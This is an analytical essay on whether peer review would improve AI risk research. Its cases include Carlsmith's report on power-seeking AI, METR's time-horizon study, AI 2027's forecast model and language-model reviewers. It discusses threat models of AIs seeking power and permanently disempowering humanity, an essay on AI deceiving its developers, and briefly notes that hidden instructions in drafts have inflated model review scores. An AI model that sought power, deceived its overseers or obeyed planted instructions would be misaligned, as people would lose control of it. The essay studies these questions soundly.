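A more direct test is to plant mistakes in a paper and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter and colleagues did this with about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Each test paper contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, and training barely helped.

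Suppose each of the slanted research group's 50 false alarms rests on one mistake, and a reviewer has the same 29% chance of spotting it as the *BMJ* reviewers had. One reviewer would leave about 36 false alarms alongside the group's 90 correct ones, raising the probability that an alarm is correct from 0.64 to 0.72. Three reviewers working independently would leave about 18, raising the probability to 0.83. In practice, three reviewers would do worse, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see, and reviewers who share the author's assumptions will miss the same ones she did.

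Review seems to be better at making authors admit what they don't know. Goodman and colleagues (1994), in *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, had assessors rate 111 medical papers as first submitted and after review and editing. Of the 34 aspects they rated, 33 improved, and the biggest gains included the discussion of limitations and the tone of the conclusions. The study had no comparison group of unreviewed papers, and some of the improvement was due to the journal's editors. But overstated conclusions are one of the main complaints about AI risk research, so reviewers' help with them would be useful.

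### Whether two panels agree

Many technical papers on AI safety go to NeurIPS, which has tested its own reviewing twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Much of their agreement could be expected by chance, because each committee rejected more than three quarters of the papers. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

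Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with several times as many papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and roughly half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

When Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among those the conference had accepted. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to another venue, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Even this sort of review could therefore remove the worst work of an institute that publishes whatever it likes. But whether NeurIPS accepted a paper or narrowly rejected it is weak evidence of the paper's quality.

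### Calls for review from inside the field

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They complained that the movement treats quick blog posts by prominent members as settled knowledge, even when those members have little training in the subject. They liked forum posts for starting discussions but wanted important decisions to rest on research reviewed by experts outside the movement.

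They also accused the movement of choosing its experts selectively. They argued that effective altruists quote Stuart Russell on AI because he wrote a standard textbook, but ignore equally distinguished climate scientists who warn of catastrophe. Peer review wouldn't fix this by itself, because someone would still have to decide which field's experts to ask.

One of their proposals is easy to adopt and deserves more attention. An organisation that commissions research would announce in advance how it would respond to a range of possible conclusions. An institute could do the same with reviews, for example by promising to withdraw a headline figure if two of three reviewers find the method unsound. This would make it much harder for the institute to ignore a review it disliked.

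Commenters were often hostile to the post's politics, but one of those who thought its reforms would dissolve EA into the general left agreed that the movement should use more outside expertise.

In August 2023, Futerman published *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which he and other researchers had written after a workshop. Its 18 signatories included Thorstad and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. The signatories argued that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that researchers can reasonably start from quite different assumptions, and that a few funders shouldn't decide which approaches get support.

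*Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* mentions peer review only once, in a call for more thought about the proper role of different places to publish. That caution makes sense, because review can also make a field more uniform. If most qualified reviewers share one approach, they may reject papers that take another, and requiring everyone to publish in journals would give those reviewers more power. One of the statement's harshest commenters nevertheless thought more peer-reviewed work on AI would be very valuable. He trusted the median reviewed study less than an Open Philanthropy report with paid reviewers, but more than the typical forum post.

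Bouchard (May 2026) makes the most practical version of this proposal in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*. Experts would review research plans as well as drafts, since spotting a flaw in a plan can save researchers months of work. Bouchard's example is METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Bouchard, METR's researchers had estimated the human times for most of the longer tasks without timing anyone, and did not make this clear until 2026.

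A commenter pointed out that Bouchard's own objections to METR hadn't been peer reviewed either. Whoever is right, peer review handles this kind of dispute well, because a reviewer doesn't need an opinion about AGI to ask for a table showing which times are measurements and which are guesses.

### Whether review earns trust

Thorstad offers no survey to support his second claim, that scholars distrust unreviewed work, and instead tells readers to ask almost any professor. Bouchard also admits not knowing whether peer review would help EA's more unusual ideas reach a wider audience.

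Better evidence comes from the US Congress. In December 2023 the leaders of the House science committee and two of its subcommittees, three Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety institute. Valerie Foushee's office announced the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They warned of "significant disagreement" among experts over how to define and measure AI safety problems, as quoted by AIPressRoom. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that a footnote gave an example of worrying research that had not gone through academic peer review. The example was a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a think tank whose president had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

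Two months later, Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) when it told NIST that the methods of AI safety lacked scientific validity. Lack of review can therefore damage a field's credibility with people who matter to it, including people from both parties.

RAND disputed the charge. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a reworded copy of the news story, includes a spokeswoman's reply that the report had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Both sides may have been telling the truth, since the committee seems to have meant review by an academic journal, while RAND meant the process it runs for its own reports. Readers of a think tank report labeled "peer reviewed" should ask who chose the reviewers and whether they could have blocked its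 publication. RAND could have settled much of this dispute by publishing the reviews.

Journal-style review may not persuade a determined critic either. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes a campaign by 27 state attorneys general to remove a chapter on climate science from a reference manual for judges. The chapter's defenders called its peer review extensive and rigorous, but the *Letter to Secretary Duffy and Director Vought* from Burlison's office objected that no scientists with differing views on the climate had independently reviewed the chapter.

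AïdaLahlou makes much the same complaint about AI risk research. The complaint can be fair, but critics can also keep making it until the reviewers agree with them. An institute can't promise to satisfy everyone. A more sensible target is the Institute of Medicine's standard of what a reasonable and informed person would suspect. Some officials may not care about reviewers' opinions at all. Physics Today (2026) reports a proposed White House rule under which peer review of federal grants would remain advisory and political appointees would use their own judgment.

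### Delay and scarce experts

The comments on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* contain most of the practical objections. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician who supports the idea, wrote that journals usually give her 60 to 90 days to review a paper. With revisions and the search for willing reviewers, the process takes at least six months and sometimes years. A test of a new AI model could be out of date by then.

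Peer review doesn't have to delay a paper's release, because authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish and submit it to a journal the same day. Readers who can't wait will have to rely on unreviewed work, as they do now, and everyone else will get a corrected version later. However, the first version may already have made the news, and few of the people who saw it will read the correction.

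The shortage of reviewers is harder to get around. Torres Latorre's last review took her 10 to 15 hours. Academics mostly review papers as part of their salaried jobs, without extra pay, and fit the work around teaching and their own research. She doubted that money would persuade her to give up a weekend at short notice. One commenter expected commercial review services to do a worse job than the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. That might be true, but it would be awkward to use a model sold by Anthropic to review research on whether Anthropic's models are dangerous.

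Another commenter said that several EA organisations had tried conventional peer review and been disappointed. His example was MIRI's "Damascus" paper, presumably *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He recalled, while warning that he might be wrong, that MIRI concluded that getting into a good journal took a lot of time, did little to improve the paper and brought little prestige. Even if he is right, this is one philosophy paper, and a careful philosophical argument may have less for reviewers to fix than a dataset with missing measurements. Bouchard suspected that the organisations hadn't liked what the reviewers told them. The commenter disagreed and blamed the slowness of the process and the difficulty of finding relevant experts.

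There may also be no suitable experts. A supporter of the pluralism statement doubted that anyone should be called an expert on existential risk, since none of the catastrophes has happened. This is a good reason to distrust a reviewer who claims to know the probability of an AI catastrophe. It matters less for the parts of an argument that concern ordinary subjects. An economist can check what a forecast assumes about investment, and a virologist can check whether an AI model's instructions would work, even if neither has studied existential risk.

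### The case for open discussion

Some people think open online discussion works better than outside peer review. It is quick, anyone can join in, and the criticism is public, so readers can see whether the author had an answer.

Bouchard's post, for example, originally recommended a paid review service that Bouchard believed belonged to the academic publisher Wiley. Torres Latorre looked at the service's website and found no sign of Wiley, no physical address, and an offer of reviews in as little as two days. Bouchard apologised and corrected the post about 25 hours after publishing it, whereas a journal would have needed months to correct an article.

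But this worked because a professional mathematician happened to read the post and click on a link. Nobody had the job of checking it. Bouchard found the survey error, but it seems to have taken a better-known critic to get it fixed. *Doing EA Better* adds that the EA Forum gives some established users up to 16 times the voting power of others and hides comments that score badly. An outsider who makes a sound objection in an irritating way may therefore get little attention.

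A LessWrong commenter suggested that online discussions work well partly because no money depends on them, and that people would start campaigning in comment threads if funders awarded grants based on them. He preferred to keep several research institutions with different cultures rather than make academic publication a condition of funding. However, funding for AI risk research may already depend on these discussions, because grantmakers read the same forums as everyone else.

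### Reviewers who dislike the subject

Outside reviewers might reject good work because they think the whole subject is silly. Thorstad's essay makes this plausible, since he says scholars are put off by, among other things, confidence in claims such as that artificial agents have a sizable chance of soon murdering us all. A reviewer who treats the conclusion as evidence of bad research will find fault with the methods. Academics in Field's survey were also much more likely than safety researchers to say that people overstate the risk.

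In an experiment reported in *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal versions of a paper with the same procedure but different results. They rated the methods more highly when the results supported the theory they favoured. Reviewers who believe in AI risk presumably do this too, so replacing them with sceptics would reverse the bias without removing it.

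If hostile reviewers block 60% of the slanted research group's alarms, whether right or wrong, 36 of its 90 correct alarms and 20 of its 50 false ones reach the public. A reader should believe a published alarm with probability 36/56, or 0.64, the same as without review, but 54 correct warnings have been lost. Reviewers make alarms more believable only if they block false ones at a higher rate than true ones. An institute that fears hostile reviewers can let them publish their objections without letting them block its paper, but then it can still ignore them when they are right.

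### Matching the review to the work

Some journals offer registered reports, for which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results, so reviewers can't mark it down for what it finds. This is close to Bouchard's idea of reviewing research proposals. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, given its size.

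Model evaluations suit this approach best. An evaluator could send its test to outside reviewers months before a new AI model comes out, settle what score would count as dangerous, and then run the test on release day. The reviewers would need a description of the test rather than access to the model. It would still be worth asking one of them to look at the results afterwards, in case the evaluator had quietly changed the plan.

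Technical studies can go to a conference or journal, with a preprint for people who can't wait. Forecasts and broad arguments are the hardest to review. Their authors would get more useful reviews if they sent each part of the argument to someone who knows that subject. For example, an engineer who builds control systems could review the claim that people won't be able to switch off a misbehaving AI.

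## Commissioning written reviews and reading the results

An institute that wants outsiders to review its work has to choose the reviewers, decide what they can do if they dislike the draft, pay them, publish their reports and record what changed as a result. A mistake at any of these steps can make a review look more independent than it was. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, left an unusually full public record of the outside review of a 2021 report by its analyst Joseph Carlsmith.

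### Choosing the reviewers

A reviewer can have ties of money, career, social circle or prior opinion. Very few people who know the subject have none of these ties, so whoever arranges the review has to decide which ones matter most for that work. The table gives rough generalisations about the people an institute might ask.

| Possible reviewer | Money | Career | Social circle | Prior opinion | Most useful for |
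|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher at another institute with EA funding | Tied to EA donors | Tied to the field | Usually shared | Usually worried | Technical detail |
| Researcher at an AI company | Tied to the company | Tied to the company | Often overlaps | Varies | How models behave in practice |
| Machine learning academic with no EA grant | No tie | Weak tie | Weak tie | Often sceptical | Experiments and statistics |
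| Virologist, economist or control engineer | No tie | No tie | No tie | Often none | One step of an argument |
| Published critic of EA | Usually no tie | Reputation as a critic | Varies | Sceptical | Shared assumptions |

A critic's career belongs in the table because someone known for attacking effective altruism might find it embarrassing to praise a report.

An invented example shows why a mixed panel often works best. Suppose a draft contains five technical mistakes and five doubtful assumptions that everyone in the field shares. An insider has a 60% chance of spotting each mistake but never notices the assumptions. An outsider has a 20% chance of spotting each mistake and a 50% chance of questioning each assumption. On average, two insiders will find 4.2 of the ten faults, two outsiders about 5.6, and one of each 5.9. But if the outsider has had no time to learn the subject and questions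 each assumption only 10% of the time, the mixed pair will find 3.9, and the institute would do better with two insiders.

The institute also shouldn't pick every reviewer itself. It could ask a published critic to nominate one, which would cost nothing and make it harder to accuse the institute of asking its friends.

### Power, timing and cost

Apart from journal review, an author can get comments from reviewers the funder commissions, an open evaluation service, or anyone who chooses to criticise the work after publication. The Unjournal is an open evaluation service for economics and social science. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Public Research Evaluation*, explain that it is not a journal and doesn't accept or reject papers. It pays experts, usually two per paper, to write a critique and rate the work on seven criteria. It publishes all the evaluations, even very critical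 ones, as the same three researchers note in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (2025).

| Form of review | Timing | Anonymity | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Before journal publication; often takes six months or more | Reviewers usually anonymous | Editor can reject the paper or demand changes | Reviewers usually unpaid; one guess is 10 to 15 hours each |
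| Commissioned by the funder | On a draft, to the funder's timetable | Author often knows the reviewers | Advice only, unless the contract says more | Guesses run from $300 to over $1,000 per reviewer |
| The Unjournal | Usually after a working paper is public | Evaluators can sign or stay anonymous | Can't block the paper, but publishes the criticism | Pays its evaluators |
| Criticism after publication | Hours to years later | Critics choose, and many use pseudonyms | Persuasion only | Free to the author; critics donate their time |

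The time and cost estimates come from comments on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*. Clara Torres Latorre, the mathematician who spent 10 to 15 hours on her last review, calculated from her salary that this time was worth $300 to $500 plus tax. Another commenter thought that was too low and endorsed estimates from two AI models. Gemini's estimate was $1,600 to $4,200 for three reviewers, and Opus's was $400 to $1,000 for one reviewer working four to six hours, or about $100 to $170 an hour. At that rate, a review of 10 to 15 hours would cost $1,000 to $2,500, and three would cost at most $7,500. Bouchard had once paid a freelancer with a relevant PhD to review a paper by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but didn't mention the price. Even $7,500 is less than 0.4% of the $2,035,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the AI Futures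 Project in 2025, so a well-funded institute can afford three reviews.

Commissioned reviewers have only the powers in their contract. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy hadn't always acted on the reviews it commissioned. An institute could guard against this by agreeing in writing that reviewers may publish their reports unedited, and that the author will answer each major objection on the same page. Reviewers would then have less need for a veto, because readers would see each objection with its answer. The institute should also pay when the report arrives, whatever the report concludes. Reviewers who hope for another commission still have a reason to be polite, so changing reviewers often helps.

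### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for worrying about AI into six premises. He gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
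3. It will be much harder to build safe ones than ones that are unsafe but still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways (65%).
5. This will permanently disempower humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives about 5%:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

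In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith announced the work as part of an Open Philanthropy project but said that the opinions were his own. Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the draft. Carlsmith published most of their reviews, along with some of his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021, and added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023. One of the longest exchanges is Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, which includes Carlsmith's replies between the paragraphs.

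The table gives each reviewer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070. GPI is the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford with close links to effective altruism.

| Reviewer | Background and ties | Estimate | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Head of MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded | Over 77% | People would respond incompetently, even after warnings |
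| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI risk researcher; later led the AI Futures Project | 65% | Powerful AI will arrive sooner than Carlsmith thinks |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster; later co-wrote *AI 2027* | 30% | The report should ask what success requires |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher; co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares | 12% | Safe AIs might hold unsafe ones in check |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 9% | The report treats decisions to release AI as too rational |
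| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher at GPI | 3.5% | Perhaps people ought to have given the AIs power |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics; no obvious tie | 2% | Learning to build such AIs probably means learning to understand their goals |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Early accidents would teach people to prevent big ones |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Soon joined the FTX Future Fund | 0.5% | People could correct most failures fairly easily |
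| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute | 0.4% | It may be easy in practice to select AIs that don't seek power |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | Under 0.001% | The report neglects links with human misuse of AI |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher at GPI, later at Vanderbilt | 0.00002% | The report needs a positive argument that AIs would seek power |

Of the ten named reviewers, only Wallace had no obvious tie to effective altruism or AI safety. The other nine gave estimates ranging from one in five million to over 77%, so those ties don't seem to have made them agree. Open Philanthropy still drew these opinions from a narrow range of backgrounds. None of the named reviewers, for example, kept dangerous machines under control for a living, and someone who did might have had useful experience of how often people manage to correct a failure in time.

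Thorstad has since warned that reviewers will soften their criticism if it will be published under their names, though his own estimate suggests that some don't. He later developed his doubts about power-seeking into a paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which argues that the leading formal results face five challenges. An academic economist also reviewed Carlsmith's report but declined to have the review published in the same form, so readers can't assume that the twelve are typical of everyone Open Philanthropy asked.

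### What the reviewers disagreed about

Soares and Kokotajlo both suspected that Carlsmith's method made the risk look too small. If someone splits an event into many steps and slightly underestimates the probability of each, the product will be much too low. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%. Kokotajlo's own six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. Soares thought it would be more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Lifland similarly complained that a report about avoiding catastrophe tends to treat survival as the default.

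Others thought Carlsmith had overestimated the risk at particular steps. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070. Aschenbrenner expected companies and governments to correct failures with help from other AI systems. He thought any AIs left uncorrected would probably have values only slightly different from the intended ones. Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted that instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect AIs to seek power.

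Nearly all of the reviewers answered the same questions, so a reader can see where they disagree. Carlsmith's overall probability is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and two premises account for a factor of 32,000 in that gap. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build, and Thorstad gave 0.1%. Their figures for the premise about permanent disempowerment were 40% and 0.5%. The reviewers were closer on incentives, where ten of the eleven who gave a separate figure put the chance that people will have strong reasons to build such systems between 50% and 90%. A donor who wanted to reduce the disagreement should therefore fund research on the difficulty of building safe systems before funding another study of incentives.

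The separate answers also exposed a possible misunderstanding. Carlsmith's summary table suggests that the second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise, which would make that very low total harder to interpret. If the reviewer had submitted only a total, such a mistake could have gone unnoticed.

### What Carlsmith changed

*Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum, reports that Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to over 10% about a year after the draft came out. The updated abstract of his report dates the increase to May 2022 but gives no reason for it.

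The reviews don't easily explain why Carlsmith raised his estimate. Of the ten that were public by then, seven gave estimates below 5% and the median was 2%, so he moved away from most of his reviewers and towards Soares and Kokotajlo. He may have been right to do so, since the objection about multiplying many steps deserves an answer however few reviewers raise it. But he may also have been reacting to new AI models or to his own further thinking. If he had added a dated sentence naming the argument or event that changed his mind, readers would know whether the reviews affected his headline estimate.

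His replies to reviewers are still valuable, because they let a reader see how he would defend each premise. The shared list of questions also made it easy to consult more people, and the forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a panel of forecasters, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

The Unjournal keeps a better record of what happens after its evaluations. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 evaluations that its staff had tracked. Sixteen papers had formal author responses. At least five papers, or about 9%, showed clear evidence of substantial revision in response to the feedback, and for seven more the authors said they intended to revise. One paper had grown by more than 3,000 lines. The 9% seems low, but some papers may not have needed much revision,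 and some authors may revise later. On the other hand, a few of the changes may have been under way before the evaluations arrived. A reader who sees that a paper has public reviews should still check whether the paper changed.

### METR's missing timings

METR's time-horizon study is a good test of whether earlier review would have helped, because critics have objected to its data as well as its conclusions. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

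Bouchard complains that METR guessed most of the human times for longer tasks and was slow to say so. If that is right, it could matter a lot, mainly for the 2025 part of METR's trend. But Bouchard doesn't count the tasks or quote METR's papers in the forum thread, so the claim isn't established.

Suppose the best models' true horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR has timed people on the short tasks but only estimates times for the long ones, and overestimates those by a factor of two, it will report a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours. That is four doublings, or one every three months, so progress will look a third faster than it was. Estimates that were too short would make progress look too slow, so missing timings don't by themselves show bias in either direction.

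An outsider who reviewed the research plan could have asked for the timings before METR started. METR might fairly have replied that paying skilled people to work on a task for days is expensive. The reviewer could then have asked METR to mark the guessed times on its graph and to show how the trend would change if those guesses were half or double the true times. A reviewer who saw only the finished draft could still have made those last two requests.

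In March 2026, METR corrected a different problem, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It described the correction in a note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction hardly affects the broad picture. A reviewer would probably have needed METR's code and some skill in statistics to find the problem. In May, METR also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

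METR has earned some trust by publicly lowering its own headline numbers, so Bouchard goes too far in advising people to believe nothing it publishes until a reliable source has verified it. But the lower numbers don't show whether METR's guesses about the long tasks were good.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of titotal's main targets was a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A curve like that reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

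$$5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50 \text{ months}$$

The starting point then hardly matters. Suppose the goal is a horizon of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A model that starts at 15 minutes needs 13 doublings, which take 37 months. One that starts about a thousand times lower, at less than a second, needs 23 doublings, which take only 46 months. If every doubling took five months, the lower starting point would add 50 months instead of about 8. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why titotal thought the forecast depended mostly on the curve's shape and very little on the data.

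titotal also found places where the computer code didn't match the written description, and objected that a graph the authors had shared showed a different curve from the ones in their model.

Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, replied for the authors. He acknowledged and corrected some of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. He thought the curve must bend upwards at some point because an AI that could do anything people can, however long it took them, would have no finite time horizon. That's a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or whether 10% is the right figure.

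An earlier reviewer could have caught much of this. Anyone comfortable with the mathematics could have changed the starting point and seen that the answer barely changed, and a programmer could have compared the code with the text. The authors had already asked more than a hundred people for feedback on the scenario, but this was apparently no substitute for assigning one person to run the model. No reviewer could have established whether AI progress would speed up, though, so even a perfectly reviewed version would have rested on the authors' judgment.

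### A code for safety research

Navaie's small survey found ten alignment papers that cited no independent checks, and Navaie proposes a code of eight principles to make such checks routine. The code requires at least one hostile replication of a major safety claim, in which an independent team tries to break the result. An author exploring an early idea mainly has to label guesses as guesses, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but an author whose claims will justify releasing an AI model has to follow all eight principles. A lottery would choose some of the high-stakes claims for independent verification, so that authors couldn't volunteer only their strongest work.

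The code also covers research that is too dangerous to publish, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Authors could show restricted material to vetted outsiders without releasing it publicly. A committee would decide what to withhold and publish its members' names and a date for reconsidering the decision. The study's lead researcher would sit on the committee, which creates a conflict of interest because she may want to hide a weakness, but the committee would usually include at least two outsiders.

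Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for hostile replications. Of the roughly $550 million in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025, that would be $27.5 million to $55 million. The lower figure would pay for more than 3,600 three-person reviews at $7,500 each. Replications cost far more, so it would buy many fewer of them, but still far more independent checking than Navaie found in the ten papers. Having funders set the money aside is the best part of the proposal, because a laboratory acting alone would pay for scrutiny that its competitors avoid.

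There is little evidence for the rest. Navaie scored eight well-known papers against the code, a second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83% of the scores. This suggests that two people can apply the code similarly, but it doesn't show that following the code makes research more accurate. Navaie says only later trials could test that.

The paper also contradicts itself. Its text states that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But in its table, where the maximum is 2, the four papers on learning from human preferences averaged 0.75, and the papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1. A careful reader could catch this without knowing anything about AI, which is a good reason to have one check the paper.

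### Reviews by language models

Good reviewers are scarce, so someone commissioning a review might consider asking a language model instead. Klotzbücher and colleagues tested this on economics and social science papers that The Unjournal had already evaluated. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro each paper and the scoring guide the human evaluators had used, then compared its results with the evaluators' for 45 papers.

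The measure of agreement was rank correlation, which is 1 if two reviewers put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between two human evaluators was only 0.43, or 0.38 in a chart that counts every pair. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the average human rating was 0.52, but this overstates the model's performance relative to a human's, because an average of two people's ratings is less erratic than either person's. After a correction for this, the model scored 0.44, about the same as another human expert.

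The result reflects the human reviewers as much as GPT-5 Pro, because one expert's rating poorly predicts another's. The human figure is also uncertain because there were so few papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.66. The model gave higher ratings than the humans on average (80.6 out of 100, compared with 74.2), and its ratings were closer to the middle for papers that humans rated very high or very low. It would therefore be least helpful on very bad papers, which are the ones an institute most needs to be warned about.

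A review's written criticisms matter more than its score. For 14 papers, the researchers compared problems listed by a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with those raised by human experts. The model found nearly all of the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro itself judged which criticisms matched, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its judgments by hand. *Results*, an online supplement, adds that a criticism the model raised isn't necessarily wrong if it's missing from the experts' list, since that list contained only the concerns that The Unjournal's managers thought most important.

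The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the comparison. This ties it to EA donors, but they have no obvious reason to want GPT-5 Pro to look good at judging economics.

Studies of machine learning papers give more reason for caution. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to the conference ICLR. The models often raised the same kinds of concern as the humans, but none reproduced the humans' distinction between papers good enough for a poster and those good enough for a talk. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by models. When people judged 15 pairs in which the scores differed most, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's 33.3%. A model reviewer could therefore favour an institute whose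 researchers had used a model to write their draft.

Averages can also hide which part of a review a model does badly. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) surveys earlier comparisons and concludes that models do well at some tasks, such as giving a review a clear structure, but that no single system consistently matches humans on every task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested whether models can tell that a research question is new. When asked for a separate judgment on 40 open questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Zyskind raised the 8% to 95% by building the answer from the model's separate judgments and checks of each cited paper.

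An institute should therefore give a model narrow questions. It could ask whether any number in the text disagrees with a table, whether the code matches the written method, or how much the result changes if the starting value is a thousand times smaller. Asking such questions might have revealed Navaie's contradiction and some of the faults in *AI 2027* before publication, for a few dollars. A person would still have to check the answers and make sure the draft contains no hidden instructions to the model, which have raised review scores in experiments.

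Running the model many times wouldn't be equivalent to consulting a panel. If the errors in ten runs have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the effective number of independent opinions gives 1.1 reviewers.

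## Asking outsiders for their own estimates

Manuscript reviewers usually stick to the author's question and evidence. A donor can instead ask outsiders to write their own case against its views or to give their own probability of an AI catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has paid for both.

### Prizes for changing a donor's mind

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest received 135 entries. Six of them shared $225,000 in prizes.

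Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that if investors expected AI to either make everybody rich or kill everybody within 30 years, they would have little reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be much higher than they are. Some researchers use an analogy with human evolution to argue that an AI's abilities could suddenly outpace its good behaviour. Quintin Pope won the same amount for arguing that evolution is no evidence for this.

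David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each won $37,500. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default deceive its developers about its goals, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates won the same amount for an essay on how uncertainty about each input changes an estimate of the risk.

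When Open Philanthropy announced the contest, Thorstad objected that its own staff would judge the entries. He said a foundation that offers a scientific prize ordinarily puts at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fills the other seats with leading experts. It also gives entrants at least six months to do original research and doesn't discourage entries over 5,000 words. If the prize is for a single piece of work, the judges don't know who wrote it. Thorstad thought many social scientists would expect a contest without these features mainly to confirm what the funder already believed.

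An organiser replied that they had considered outside judges, but the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to tell whether an essay had done so. That is a fair defence of having some staff on the panel. But the organiser also admitted that staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview because they weren't used to that person's way of arguing. Outside judges could have awarded a second set of prizes, and any essay they admired but the staff had passed over would have been worth another look.

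The organiser described the winning entries as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, which doesn't fit the prediction that the contest would confirm the funder's beliefs. But a prize costs a donor little. Open Philanthropy spent $300,000 in total, including a separate $75,000 award for a forecasting tournament, which is less than 0.2% of the $168 million it committed to AI safety in 2024.

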